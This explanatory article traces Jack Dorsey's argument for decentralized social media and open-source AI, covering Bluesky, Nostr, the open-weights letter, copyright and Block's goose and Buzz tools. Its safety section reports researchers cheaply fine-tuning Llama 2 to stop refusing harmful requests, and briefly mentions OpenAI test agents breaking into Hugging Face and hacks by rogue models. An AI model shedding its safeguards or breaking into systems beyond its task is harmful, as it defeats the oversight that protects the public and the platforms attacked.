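# Jack Dorsey's case for open-source, decentralized AI

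## How did Jack Dorsey come to oppose central control of online platforms?

Jack Dorsey is an American programmer and entrepreneur who co-founded the social network Twitter, served twice as its chief executive, and now runs Block, the payments company that began as Square. He argues that artificial intelligence should be open source and that many people and organisations should share control over it, because otherwise a few companies would decide how everyone else uses it. Most of this argument comes from an earlier one about social media, which he developed between roughly 2019 and 2024, first while running Twitter and later while funding projects that might replace platforms like it.

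Open-source software has code that anyone may read, use, change and share under a public licence. The idea is harder to apply to AI models, which consist mostly of trained numerical parameters, called weights, and contain little readable code. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer has published its training data and code. People can use a closed model only through its owner's service. A protocol is a public set of rules that lets independently run programs exchange data. Email, which no company owns as a whole, works this way. Someone with a Gmail account can write to someone on a university's server because both servers follow the same rules.

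Dorsey left his position as Twitter's chief executive in November 2021. Soon afterwards he posted an apology on the site, which the trade publication ITPro reported in *Jack Dorsey admits regret for helping to centralise the internet*. "Centralising discovery and identity into corporations really damaged the internet," he wrote, and he accepted part of the blame. Discovery is how people find posts and accounts, while identity covers the account itself and who has the power to take it away. Dorsey came to back separate remedies for the two.

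### From platform to protocol

Twitter started out close to being a protocol. Mike Masnick (2026), in *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel*, recalls that the company at first encouraged outside programmers to build on it, then closed that access under commercial pressure. Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt, has a stake in this history because he now holds Dorsey's old seat on the board of Bluesky, a rival network. But Dorsey gave the same account in a thread on 11 December 2019, describing an early Twitter "so open" that many people expected it to become a decentralized internet standard, according to *Twitter is funding five developers to build decentralized standards for social media*, an article on The Block, a news site with no link to Dorsey's company.

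The thread announced that Twitter would pay for an independent team of up to five people, called Bluesky, to find or build an open standard for social media, and that Twitter would eventually become a client of that standard. Two of the reasons, SiliconANGLE (2019) reported, were that central platforms struggled to deal with abuse and misinformation and that they drew attention towards "controversy and outrage". Dorsey also thought that the value of social media was moving from hosting posts to the algorithms that recommend them. Engadget's *Twitter will fund development of an open social media standard* (2019) quotes him as writing that these algorithms were mostly proprietary and that "one can't choose or build alternatives. Yet."

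Ten months later, Dorsey turned that last complaint into a proposal to Congress. On 28 October 2020, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on Section 230, the law that shields American platforms from most liability for what their users post. *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (Dorsey, 2020), his written statement, described a button Twitter had introduced in December 2018 that let people switch from the company's ranking to a plain newest-first list. Twitter controlled both orderings. Dorsey called the button a good start and said the next step would be to let people choose "algorithms created by third parties to rank and filter their content". He credited the idea to Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, who had put it to a Senate subcommittee the year before. Under this approach, called algorithmic choice, users choose among competing providers' programs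 for ranking what they see.

Dorsey was franker about the business side in *The End of Social Media*, a May 2024 interview with Mike Solana (2024) for the online magazine Pirate Wires. Twitter had depended on brand advertising, which Dorsey called the company's "core, critical sin". He said that if a large advertiser disliked something on the site and threatened to withdraw a budget worth perhaps 20% of revenue, the company had no choice but to comply, because otherwise its share price would fall and employees would leave. He said the governments of India, Turkey, Russia and Nigeria had also put pressure on Twitter, by threatening its staff with arrest or raiding their homes and offices. His solution was to build Twitter on a protocol from which it could not remove content, so that nobody would gain anything by pressuring the company. He also said that suspending Donald Trump had been right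 for Twitter as a business but "wrong for the world and the internet", because no one should have the power to do it.

Dorsey's reasons changed somewhat between the 2019 thread and the 2024 interview. He first presented an open standard partly as a better way to handle abuse and misinformation, but later valued it mainly because it would put removal out of the company's control. Twitter's suspension of Trump in January 2021 may explain some of the change. The plan was also partly self-interested, which Dorsey did not hide. A protocol would have relieved Twitter of its most expensive decisions and some liability, while still letting it earn money by showing people the posts.

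Bluesky got built, but not the way Dorsey had wanted. He recalls that Twitter gave the project $14 million. Twitter chose Jay Graber to lead it, and she set it up as a separate company. After Elon Musk's bid for Twitter put Bluesky's funding in doubt, she brought in investors and a board. People fleeing Musk's Twitter then joined Bluesky and asked the team to add moderation tools and remove other users, which it did. "This is literally repeating all the mistakes we made as a company," Dorsey told Solana. He deleted his account and, in early May 2024, gave up his board seat, arguing that a protocol neither needs nor should have a board.

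Graber answered that the team had carried out Dorsey's vision in a way she did not think he fully understood, as *Jack Dorsey and Bluesky* (2024) records. In Techdirt's *Bluesky Is Building The Decentralized Social Media Jack Dorsey Wants*, Masnick also disagreed with Dorsey's verdict on Bluesky, though he agreed with much of what Dorsey had said in the interview. They have a point, because in the same interview Dorsey called an "algorithm store", where people choose how they see conversations, the greatest idea in the project, and by then Bluesky had offered one for almost a year. He objected to the company behind Bluesky and its willingness to remove people.

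Dorsey also did not think that a friendlier owner solved the problem. He had supported Musk's purchase of Twitter and had urged him in text messages to turn it into an open-source protocol, but Musk did not do so. In the 2024 interview, Dorsey praised Musk's policies at X, formerly Twitter, but warned that Musk "could certainly be compromised" and that users had no guarantees. Masnick reports that in August 2026 X sent legal demands that shut down Nitter and Xcancel, two services that let people read posts without visiting X.

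By the time he left Bluesky, Dorsey was already funding Nostr, an open protocol with no company or board behind it, created by the pseudonymous Brazilian programmer fiatjaf. OpenSats, a charity that pays developers of free software, announced $10 million from Dorsey's philanthropic fund in *Additional Funding from #startsmall*, dated 4 May 2023. Half of it was for Nostr. A further $21 million followed exactly a year later, within days of his break with Bluesky, and OpenSats set aside $5 million of that for its Nostr Fund. In 2025 Dorsey gave another $10 million to a collective named "and Other Stuff", whose developers had met on Nostr, as Engadget reported in *Jack Dorsey backs an open-source development collective with $10 million*.

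### How Bluesky and Nostr separate storing from ranking

On an ordinary platform, one company stores the posts and decides their order. Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, which splits this work among programs that different people can operate. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (Kleppmann, Frazee and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Bluesky staff, traces a post through the system. The post goes first to a personal data server, which holds everything its author has published. Another server, called a relay (the word means something else on Nostr), gathers updates from all the data servers it can find and sends them out as a single public stream. A program called the App View reads the stream, counts likes and puts replies into threads.

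Separate programs called feed generators rank the posts, and anyone can write and run one. When a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed generator and receives a ranked list, as *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains in its account of a feed that recommends academic papers. The list contains only post identifiers, so the App View looks up the posts and sends them to the user's screen. Someone who dislikes the order can open a different feed and keep the same account, followers and pool of posts.

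Nostr has fewer parts. A user holds a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The public key serves as the user's identity, and the secret key signs each message so that anyone can check who wrote it. The user's app sends the signed message to one or more relays, servers that store messages and pass them on. A reader's app fetches messages from relays the reader has chosen, then ranks and displays the messages. The account belongs to neither the relay nor the app, because no relay issued the key. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network*, put the network's total at more than 100 million posts.

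When posts are stored separately from the feeds that rank them, each feed can order the same posts differently. Suppose a server holds three posts and two feeds rank them. Feed A adds likes and replies but counts each reply three times, on the theory that replies keep people on the site. Feed B ignores replies and divides likes by the post's age in hours.

| Post | Age (hours) | Likes | Replies | Feed A: likes + 3 × replies | Feed B: likes ÷ hours |
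|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about an election | 6 | 40 | 60 | 220 (1st) | 6.7 (3rd) |
| Photograph of a garden | 3 | 90 | 6 | 108 (2nd) | 30 (1st) |
| Notice of a road closure | 1 | 8 | 1 | 11 (3rd) | 8 (2nd) |

Two ranking formulas can put the same quarrel at the top of one feed and the bottom of another without anyone deleting or editing a post. On a platform with a single feed, whoever picks the formula decides the order for everyone. This is why Dorsey told Solana that "freedom of speech, not reach", a policy of keeping a post up but showing it to few people, amounts to another tool of censorship.

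Bluesky and Nostr differ in how easily users can get away from a decision they dislike. Bluesky's company can drop an account from its index of the network, but Kleppmann and colleagues reply that anyone else may build an index that includes it, which they call "credible exit". In July 2024, keeping a live copy of all the public data cost $153 a month, not including the cost of building an index from it. A Nostr relay can also block a user, but the user only has to take the same key to another relay. The drawback is disorder, since two Nostr users who share no relay can't see each other's replies. Users must also look after their own keys, whereas Bluesky holds its users' keys and can reset a forgotten password. Dorsey conceded in the interview that Nostr was "weird and hard to use".

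### Free speech and free will

On 5 June 2024, a month after leaving Bluesky's board, Dorsey discussed money, social media and AI with the macroeconomist Lyn Alden at the Oslo Freedom Forum, a human rights conference. The fullest report of their session, *The Power of Open Source* (2024), is Christiaan Hetzner's *Twitter founder Jack Dorsey warns social media algorithms are draining people* (2024), which Fortune magazine published the next day. "I think the free speech debate is a complete distraction right now," Dorsey said. He thought the real debate should be about free will.

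Dorsey had a feedback loop in mind. People show a platform what interests them, deliberately by following accounts and unintentionally by what they click. The ranking program then shows them more of it and treats their reactions as new evidence of what they like. Over time, the record of someone's tastes becomes partly a record of the program's earlier guesses. Arguments about free speech concern which posts may appear. If Dorsey is right, ranking has already influenced what people want to read before that question comes up, so a site that removed nothing could still steer its users.

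Dorsey's remarks in Hetzner's report include no measurements of how much the loop influences people. A narrowing feed also doesn't amount to a loss of free will, since people get bored, notice, and close the app. A few weeks earlier, Dorsey had praised X's algorithm to Solana, saying that after he unfollowed everyone, the site went on showing him the same people's posts, if anything a little better chosen. In Oslo, he said that this ability to read people from their behaviour "knows us better than we know us" and is "super dangerous" to rely on.

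Musk had by then published code from X's ranking system, but Dorsey said the algorithm was still in effect a black box, because nobody can predict what it will show in a given case and its owner can change it at any time. The code alone is not enough to predict the results because it only sets out how to calculate a score. The scores also depend on trained parameters and a constant flow of data about what millions of people are doing, and a reader of the code has neither. Dorsey proposed a marketplace of algorithms instead, in which people pick the black box they trust most, switch whenever they like, or build their own. He had the same worry about the "five companies" he saw building AI tools that everyone would come to depend on.

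But a marketplace of feeds doesn't show users how the algorithms work. A stranger's feed may be as hard to predict as X's, and the stranger can rewrite it overnight. Some people will also knowingly choose a feed full of quarrels. Users do gain the ability to leave, but that restrains the makers of feeds only if decent alternatives exist and people try them.

### How many people choose

Bluesky has let anyone publish a custom feed since 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, scanned 33.2 million accounts in January 2026 and found 88,302 custom feeds, published by 41,955 people. About 39,000 of the feeds had no likes. Among the rest, the median feed had three likes, only 121 had more than a thousand, and the most popular had 50,757.

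Those likes total 1.32 million. Even if every one came from a different person, no more than about 4% of the accounts in the scan had ever liked a custom feed, and the true share must be lower because many people like several. The count misses anyone who uses a feed without liking it, since the protocol publishes no record of who pins or reads one. Many of the accounts also belong to people who no longer visit. Bluesky had about 10.7 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, less than half its late-2024 level, according to the Similarweb estimates in Slashdot's *Bluesky's Active User Base Shrinks 52% Over 18 Months*. As a share of those monthly users, the maximum is roughly 12%, still a small minority. People who keep the defaults can still read posts that aren't ranked by engagement, because one of Bluesky's two standard feeds lists posts from followed accounts, newest first.

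The available feeds are also modest. Of the 24 creators whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed, 23 selected posts by keyword, a few of them also using lists of approved accounts, and one had built a feed that adapts to the individual reader. A keyword feed about gardening is useful, but it doesn't compete with the ranking systems that worried Dorsey in Oslo. The interviews suggest why so few people try to build one that does. Outside creators can't match Bluesky's data on how users interact with posts, they hear little from their readers, and they work unpaid. Most of them rely on one of a handful of feed-building tools, and earlier research found that a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024.

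The servers are concentrated as well. *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power*, an undated and fairly old essay, reported that over 99% of people used only the Bluesky company's infrastructure. Independent operators have built the missing pieces of infrastructure, and according to the newsletter *Bluesky Report*, a few people have used the network without using any of the company's machines. People can therefore avoid the company's servers, but they have little incentive to do so while those servers are free.

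Even Nostr, which has no company at its center, "is indeed centralized" today, according to its creator, fiatjaf. He posted two identical notes at the same moment, one to three relays and the other only to the relay listed in his profile. If apps looked for users' posts on the relays they list, the notes should have done about equally well. The responses differed noticeably within two minutes, though fiatjaf acknowledged that the results were skewed.

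## Why does Dorsey want AI to be open source, and does the argument hold?

Dorsey objects that a few AI companies control something everyone uses, and that nobody outside them can change how it works. He had already made the same objection to platforms such as Twitter. He developed the argument in interviews, talks and posts between June 2023 and January 2025. It has five premises.

1. A handful of companies are coming to supply the AI that everyone depends on. Dorsey spoke of five in Oslo in June 2024, according to Hetzner, and at the Africa Bitcoin Conference that December he talked of knowledge locked inside five companies.
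2. The public helped to create that knowledge without pay. Dorsey raised the position of unpaid users in the same December talk.
3. A company that controls a system people depend on can steer them, and advertisers or governments can put pressure on the company. Dorsey drew this lesson from running Twitter.
4. Openness is a better check on these companies than regulation. In an interview in June 2023, Dorsey disagreed with Elon Musk, who wanted governments to regulate AI, and praised Meta's open model.
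5. Companies can build good models and still publish them. In January 2025 Dorsey praised the development approach of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released its R1 model a week earlier, as Schwartz reported in *Block launches open-source AI agent Goose* (2025).

Dorsey concludes that AI should be open source, so that no small group of companies controls it.

The point about unpaid users supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Most of the people who wrote the books, posts and web pages that models learn from got nothing for it, but publishing a model's weights wouldn't pay them either. They would get the same free download as everyone else, including companies that had contributed nothing. Someone who accepts the premise could just as well ask for royalties or a tax.

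Neither of the models that Dorsey praised was open source in the strict sense. Meta's model at the time of the 2023 interview was LLaMA, which the company had offered only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. R1 is an open-weight model, but DeepSeek has not released its training data, so people who download it can't check what it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification carried over from open-source software into the AI debate. They also warn that technology giants can use openness to entrench their own power. For instance, a company that sells chips or cloud computing gains customers when good models are free.

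### Feeds are cheap and models are not

Dorsey's remedy for social media was to let users choose among ranking programs. This was plausible partly because such programs take little time or money to build. A volunteer can replace a simple keyword feed in a weekend.

Nobody replaces a leading AI model that way. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips. Observers considered this startlingly cheap. Running R1 also takes a lot of memory. At one byte each, its 671 billion parameters alone fill 671 gigabytes, about 21 times the memory of a laptop with 32 gigabytes. DeepSeek also published much smaller models that fit on a laptop, but they are less capable.

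Specialised models cost less. In October 2026 Block's *Dessa* page introduced a speech model from a small laboratory that reports directly to Dorsey. The team trained it on a single Nvidia rack, a cabinet of 72 linked processors, and it runs on a high-end MacBook. A medium-sized company can afford to train a model this way, but a hobbyist can't. The model can hold a lifelike conversation, but it does not replace one that writes software.

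Open weights therefore give many more people the power to use a model than the power to make one. Someone who has the weights can move them to another host, retrain them for a new purpose, or keep using the same version indefinitely. But the next version still depends on a company that can pay for the training and is willing to give away the result. An AI company could become closed under commercial pressure, as Twitter did. Unlike Twitter, it could not take back what it had already released, so users would still have a working model, though it would become outdated.

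The comparison with social media is also weak because individuals can leave a closed AI model more easily than users could leave Twitter. People find it hard to leave a platform because their friends and followers stay behind. When they leave a chatbot, they lose some saved conversations and a few habits, and several companies compete for them. Businesses have more to lose by switching, because they may have spent years fitting their data and working methods to one supplier's model.

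On the other hand, open models may be useful even if few individuals choose one themselves. Few Bluesky users seem to use custom feeds, but cloud providers and app makers can choose an AI model for millions of customers. If companies that sell closed models know these buyers could switch to an open-weight model, they have a reason to keep prices down and terms reasonable.

### The Open Weights letter

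In July 2026 the question became political in Washington. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes its release as a shock to Silicon Valley. Reports followed that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies against restricting open weights (Fortune, 2026). The letter later had more than 250 signatories, and Microsoft's copy, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists Block among them.

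Block (2026) explained its decision on 31 July in a post that quotes nobody, so the words are the company's and not Dorsey's, though they are close to what he had been saying. The company wrote that control over foundational technologies "should be broadly distributed rather than concentrated". It also called open source a civic resource and a public good, and promised to engage "constructively on reasonable safeguards". Its claim about security was more cautious than the one in the letter it had signed. The letter says openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, while Block wrote that openness can strengthen security if someone invests enough in auditing and maintenance.

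Many signatories of the open-weights letter had money at stake. None of the first 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run. The later signatures are more surprising. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two laboratories shared a position against open-model advocates. OpenAI and Google then signed within days, after coverage had focused on their absence, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*.

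OpenAI could sign because signing committed it to very little. The signatories ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". None of them has to publish a model, so a company can support all of this and keep its best work closed. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that the letter and a seemingly contrary one from within the industry point towards the same future. Resolving Dorsey's complaint about five companies would take much more than the letter requests. If the government granted every request, those companies could go on as before, though they would probably face more competition.

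### Nobody can recall published weights

The main objection to open weights concerns safety. A company that runs a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters and monitors its use on the company's own servers, and can close the account of anyone who misuses it. Someone who downloads the weights runs the model without the company's filters and can train it to stop refusing. In 2023 the researchers Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200, after which it refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in their tests. If a developer discovers a danger after release, it can publish a safer version, but people with bad intentions will keep the old one.

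Microsoft and the other signatories concede most of this. They write that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The dispute is over what to conclude from these facts.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, answered the letter in a statement on Anthropic's website. He opposed a ban on open weights and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. He added that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But he rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available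 materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

The signatories' case for outside scrutiny is stronger for finding faults than for fixing them. Thousands of researchers can examine an open-weight model, and they may well notice faults its developer missed. When someone finds a fault in ordinary open-source software, the maintainers issue a fix and most users install it because they want the program to be secure. But a criminal who values a model for its missing safeguards won't want to install the fix. The argument that wide access helps defenders also depends on the field. A hospital's security team can use a strong model to find holes in its network and close them within days, so wide access may well favour defenders in cybersecurity,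 but no comparable patch exists for a new biological virus.

Closed models have also failed. Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, but someone put the weights online within about a week, and Meta's takedown notices did not undo the leak. In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) lists an "AI Kill Switch Act" that lawmakers proposed in response to hacks by rogue models. Closed systems have the advantage that a developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but outsiders have to trust the developer to notice the trouble and act.

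Dorsey's concern about power has most force here. The same permanence that worries Amodei protects users if the company changes its owner or policy, or if a government pressures it. This protection can't be separated from the risk of misuse, and how to weigh the two depends on what the model can do. A model that summarises documents poses little danger, so permanence is nearly all gain. But if a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a single bad user might do more harm than years of high prices and biased answers from a closed supplier. Kimi K3 matters because it brought open weights close to the frontier, where models are more likely to have such dangerous abilities.

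Anthropic sells closed models, so it would gain if Amodei's proposal slowed open competitors. Critics including David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, say that heavier scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established firms benefit from rules that keep others out. Masnick accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. Amodei points to proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. That would help small developers but not an open developer approaching the frontier, the kind most likely to weaken the control of the five companies in Dorsey's argument. Amodei also admits that the tests would work only if they were global and the Chinese government took part.

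Still, testing before release suits open weights better than most other rules do. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that policy proposals often assume a single company controls distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. An open-source project can't meet a duty to supervise its users. In recent California debates, open-source developers pointed out such mismatches, and lawmakers changed the bills in response without giving up their safety goals. Testing before release avoids this problem because the developer still has full control at that point.

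Block did something similar with Dessa, a voice model that laughs, interrupts and murmurs along as people do. Block offered a small group of safety researchers early access to look for risks the company had not anticipated. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, calls convincing voice models "an incredible gift to scammers". The risks of a model that can run on a laptop should be found before the public has the file.

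Dorsey has answered the objection about concentrated power at length, and his praise of DeepSeek partly answers the one about cost. His position on safety is less developed. According to a summary the news site Decrypt published on 16 September 2026, he backs independent testing and would accept narrowly justified restrictions. That would put him closer to Amodei than their companies' choices about the letter suggest, and some way from the view he took when he disagreed with Musk in 2023. This position leaves open who would do the testing and whether a developer could publish a model that had failed. Block's own policy proposals for open source include security audits, legal protection for maintainers, and trial periods in which regulators learn how a rule would work. These would help with maintained software, but they don't deal with a dangerous model already in circulation.

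### "Delete all IP law"

On 11 April 2025 Dorsey posted "delete all IP law" on X, and Musk replied, "I agree." Intellectual property law covers copyright, patents, trademarks and trade secrets, but most of the debate that followed was about copyright and AI.

Ed Newton-Rex, whose non-profit Fairly Trained certifies AI companies that license their training data, saw the exchange as a declaration of war by technology executives on creators who don't want others to profit from their work without permission. Nicole Shanahan, a lawyer and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s 2024 running mate, objected that IP law is the only thing separating human creations from AI creations, and offered to discuss reform instead. Dorsey replied that creativity separates them, and that the current system limits creativity and leaves payment to gatekeepers who don't pay fairly. He also wrote that there are much better ways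 to pay creators, but he didn't describe one that would work once anyone could copy anything.

The post is hard to reconcile with what he had said in Nairobi four months earlier about people who go unpaid. Copyright is the main legal tool a novelist or newspaper has for demanding money from an AI company. In June 2025 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a case about its Llama models, but warned that training on protected books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. The courts were still considering the issue in September 2026, when the Trump administration,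 citing national security, backed OpenAI in what Faegre Drinker calls a landmark copyright case. Without copyright, authors would lose such claims against every AI company, and the largest closed companies would save the most money.

Abolition would help open AI in some ways. Developers of open models could train on any text they could obtain, without the legal costs that rich companies can more easily afford. People could also freely share leaked weights. Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA relied on copyright, although it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

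Abolishing copyright and trade secret law would not oblige any company to publish its models. A closed model stays closed because the company keeps its weights on private, password-protected servers and sends customers only the model's answers. Without copyright, outsiders could legally copy the weights, but they still couldn't get access to them. If trade secret law were abolished too, a departing employee could more easily take the weights to a rival, and companies would probably respond by guarding them more tightly.

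Abolition would also damage part of the open-source movement. Share-alike licences, such as the GNU General Public License, let anyone use and change a program on condition that whoever distributes a changed version shares its source code under the same terms. The condition works because copying the program would otherwise infringe its author's copyright. Without copyright, a company could improve a shared program and sell the result while keeping the new code secret. Permissive licences, which require little more than credit to the author, would be less affected.

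When Sweden's Pirate Party proposed cutting copyright to five years, Richard Stallman, who wrote the GNU licence, pointed out in 2009 that free programs would enter the public domain with their source code, while the makers of closed programs could keep theirs hidden. He suggested requiring those makers to deposit their source code when they released a program, so that the public would receive it once the copyright expired. A similar requirement to deposit model weights would bring closed AI companies closer to what Dorsey wants than repealing copyright would, but the safety objection would apply again once the weights were released.

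## Do Block's AI tools reduce dependence on a few firms?

Since January 2025, Block has published several AI tools under open-source licences. The best known is goose, an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. To judge how far such a tool frees its users from the large AI companies, it helps to ask whether they can read the code, switch to another company's model, run everything on their own machines, and train a comparable model themselves. Goose meets some of these criteria but not others, because it contains no model of its own.

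### How goose carries out a task

A language model only takes in text and produces text. It can write a correction to a program, but it can't open the file, save the change or check that the program now works. goose does these things for the model. In Sequoia Capital's *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*, an interview from the second half of 2025, Block's chief technology officer compared the model to a brain in a jar and goose to its arms and legs.

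goose reaches its tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A developer wraps a tool, such as a document search or a command line, in a small program that lists what the tool can do and what input it needs. Any agent that follows the protocol can then use the tool, whichever company supplies the agent's model.

Suppose a till program adds 8% sales tax to three items at $1.15 each and arrives at $3.72, but a test in the same folder expects $3.73. The program rounds the tax on each item to 9 cents, which makes 27 cents. It should calculate the tax on the whole $3.45, which rounds to 28. The programmer types: "Find out why the receipt test fails and fix it." With a model that runs on a supplier's servers, the loop in goose's documentation would go roughly like this:

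| Step | On the user's machine | Sent to the model supplier | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goose takes the request | The request and a list of available tools | A call to the tool that reads files |
| 2 | goose opens the till program | The program's text | A call that replaces the rounding line |
| 3 | goose edits the file | Confirmation of the edit | A call that runs the test |
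| 4 | goose runs the test | The test's output, a pass | A short summary of the fix |
| 5 | goose displays the summary | Nothing until the user replies | Nothing |

If an edit fails, or the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, goose sends back the error so that the model can try something else. Suppliers usually charge for the amount of text their models process, so goose deletes old material and summarises some of the rest as the conversation grows. goose is free, but its users may still have to pay the model supplier.

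The documentation calls goose "local-first", and the agent normally runs on the user's own machine. The supplier still receives whatever the model reads. In this example that is a harmless till program, but in another task it could be a customer list.

Users can avoid this by choosing a different model. At the launch, Schwartz reported that goose could work with OpenAI's closed o1 or DeepSeek's open-weight R1. goose also connects to Ollama, a program that runs open-weight models on the user's own computer. The text in the table's third column then stays on that computer, although a tool that searches Google Drive would still contact Google. Prasanna said that some people used Qwen and DeepSeek models because they didn't want "a single token to leave their laptop". He said many preferred Anthropic's closed Claude models for coding.

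goose can even pass the whole job to another agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The other agent then runs the tools itself, and goose is little more than the window through which the user gives instructions.

### Hours saved and a flawed messaging app

People will only use an independent tool if it is good enough. According to Sequoia Capital, Block's engineers reported that goose saved them eight to ten hours a week, or 20–25% of a 40-hour week. Block also tracked "manual hours saved" across the company and expected the figure to reach 25% by the end of 2025. Prasanna said this complicated metric combined qualitative and quantitative signals, but he didn't break it down. He was also speaking to a friendly interviewer, since Sequoia's Roelof Botha had joined Block's board in 2010.

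Outsiders can't tell how much faster Block's work became, because they don't know what counts as a manual hour or how similar teams did without AI. Engineers' own estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is a better reason to distrust the engineers' estimates than to think goose slows anyone down.

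At a 2025 Human Rights Foundation (HRF) workshop, Dorsey and HRF's technical lead, Justin Moon, used AI to make a website for a human rights organisation in eight minutes using only voice commands, according to HRF (2025). HRF hopes this method, known as vibe coding, will let activists without technical training build tools that resist censorship and surveillance.

Bitchat, which Dorsey published in July 2025, was a more serious test. The app passes encrypted messages between phones over Bluetooth, so it needs no internet connection or central server. Dorsey called it a weekend project, and Prasanna said Dorsey had built the first version with goose, though other people later contributed.

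Dorsey presented the app as secure before any outside expert had reviewed it. Within days, the security researcher Alex Radocea found that the app didn't properly verify users' identities. An attacker could pose as one of a user's favourite contacts, and encryption would do little to protect messages sent to the impostor. Radocea asked on the project's page how to report security problems. Dorsey closed the request without comment, then reopened it and invited people to report problems there. He also added a warning not to rely on the app's security until someone had reviewed it. The project later replaced its home-made encryption scheme with one based on Noise, an established framework.

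Radocea could find the flaw so quickly because Dorsey had published the code, which is a point in favour of openness. But goose had helped Dorsey write the app faster, not check it faster, and mistakes in a messaging app for activists can get people arrested. In its 17 July announcement, HRF praised Bitchat and how quickly it was created, but did not mention the flaw.

### Who controls goose

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced a new body. Block contributed goose to it, Anthropic contributed MCP, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving instructions to coding agents (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

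The move changed little about what users may do with goose. *Will GooseAI Soar as an AI Disruptor?* (Jungco, 2025) lists goose's licence as Apache 2.0, while a page of goose's documentation lists it as MIT. Both licences let anyone copy, change and sell the software, so even before the move, users could have continued with their own version if Block had abandoned the project.

Block gave up its sole control of the official version of goose. Technical steering committees set the roadmaps, not the companies that fund the foundation, and each project keeps its technical autonomy, according to Particle.news' *Industry Heavyweights Launch Agentic AI Foundation Under the Linux Foundation*. Members therefore can't formally buy control of goose with their fees, but much still depends on who writes and approves the code. A small team at Block led by the engineer Brad Axen created goose, and moving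 it to the foundation doesn't by itself bring in maintainers from outside Block.

Besides Block, the foundation's top tier of members includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, much the same companies whose power worries Dorsey. They have good commercial reasons to support a shared protocol, because a model is worth more to customers when it can reach their files and software. When the foundation was announced, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported the protocol, and developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents.

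MCP nevertheless makes it easier to leave any one of these companies. A business that has connected its sales records and documents through MCP can change models without rebuilding every connection. It may still have to rewrite some instructions and check the results, since models differ in how well they use tools. The foundation has no authority over the models, so each supplier can still raise its prices, withdraw a model or change which requests its models refuse.

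### Buzz, Berd and Dessa

Block's next large release, in July 2026, was Buzz, an open-source workspace where people and AI agents share chat channels, code and files. Every message, code change and approval is a signed Nostr message. Each agent has its own key and a limited authorisation signed by its owner, as an engineer explains in Block's *Buzz!*. A team can therefore see which agent did what and cut off a misbehaving agent without replacing its owner's key.

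Buzz uses Nostr's signatures but not its spread of servers. According to Block's *Buzz*, the project's code page, a standard installation has a single relay, which holds the official record. Whoever runs the relay can shut out a member or switch off the workspace. Members would keep their keys and could still prove who wrote any messages they had saved, but the conversation would be lost unless someone had a copy. A team that wants control has to run its own relay. Block's employees use an internal version that connects to Block's relay.

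Buzz works with Claude Code, Codex, goose and other agents, and a project keeps its history and permissions when the team changes models. Members can also run models on one another's computers, without sending their prompts through the Buzz server. A small team with one powerful machine could use it to share an open-weight model. Block released Buzz as early software, with mobile apps and some approval steps unfinished. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the company had published no adoption figures beyond its own use.

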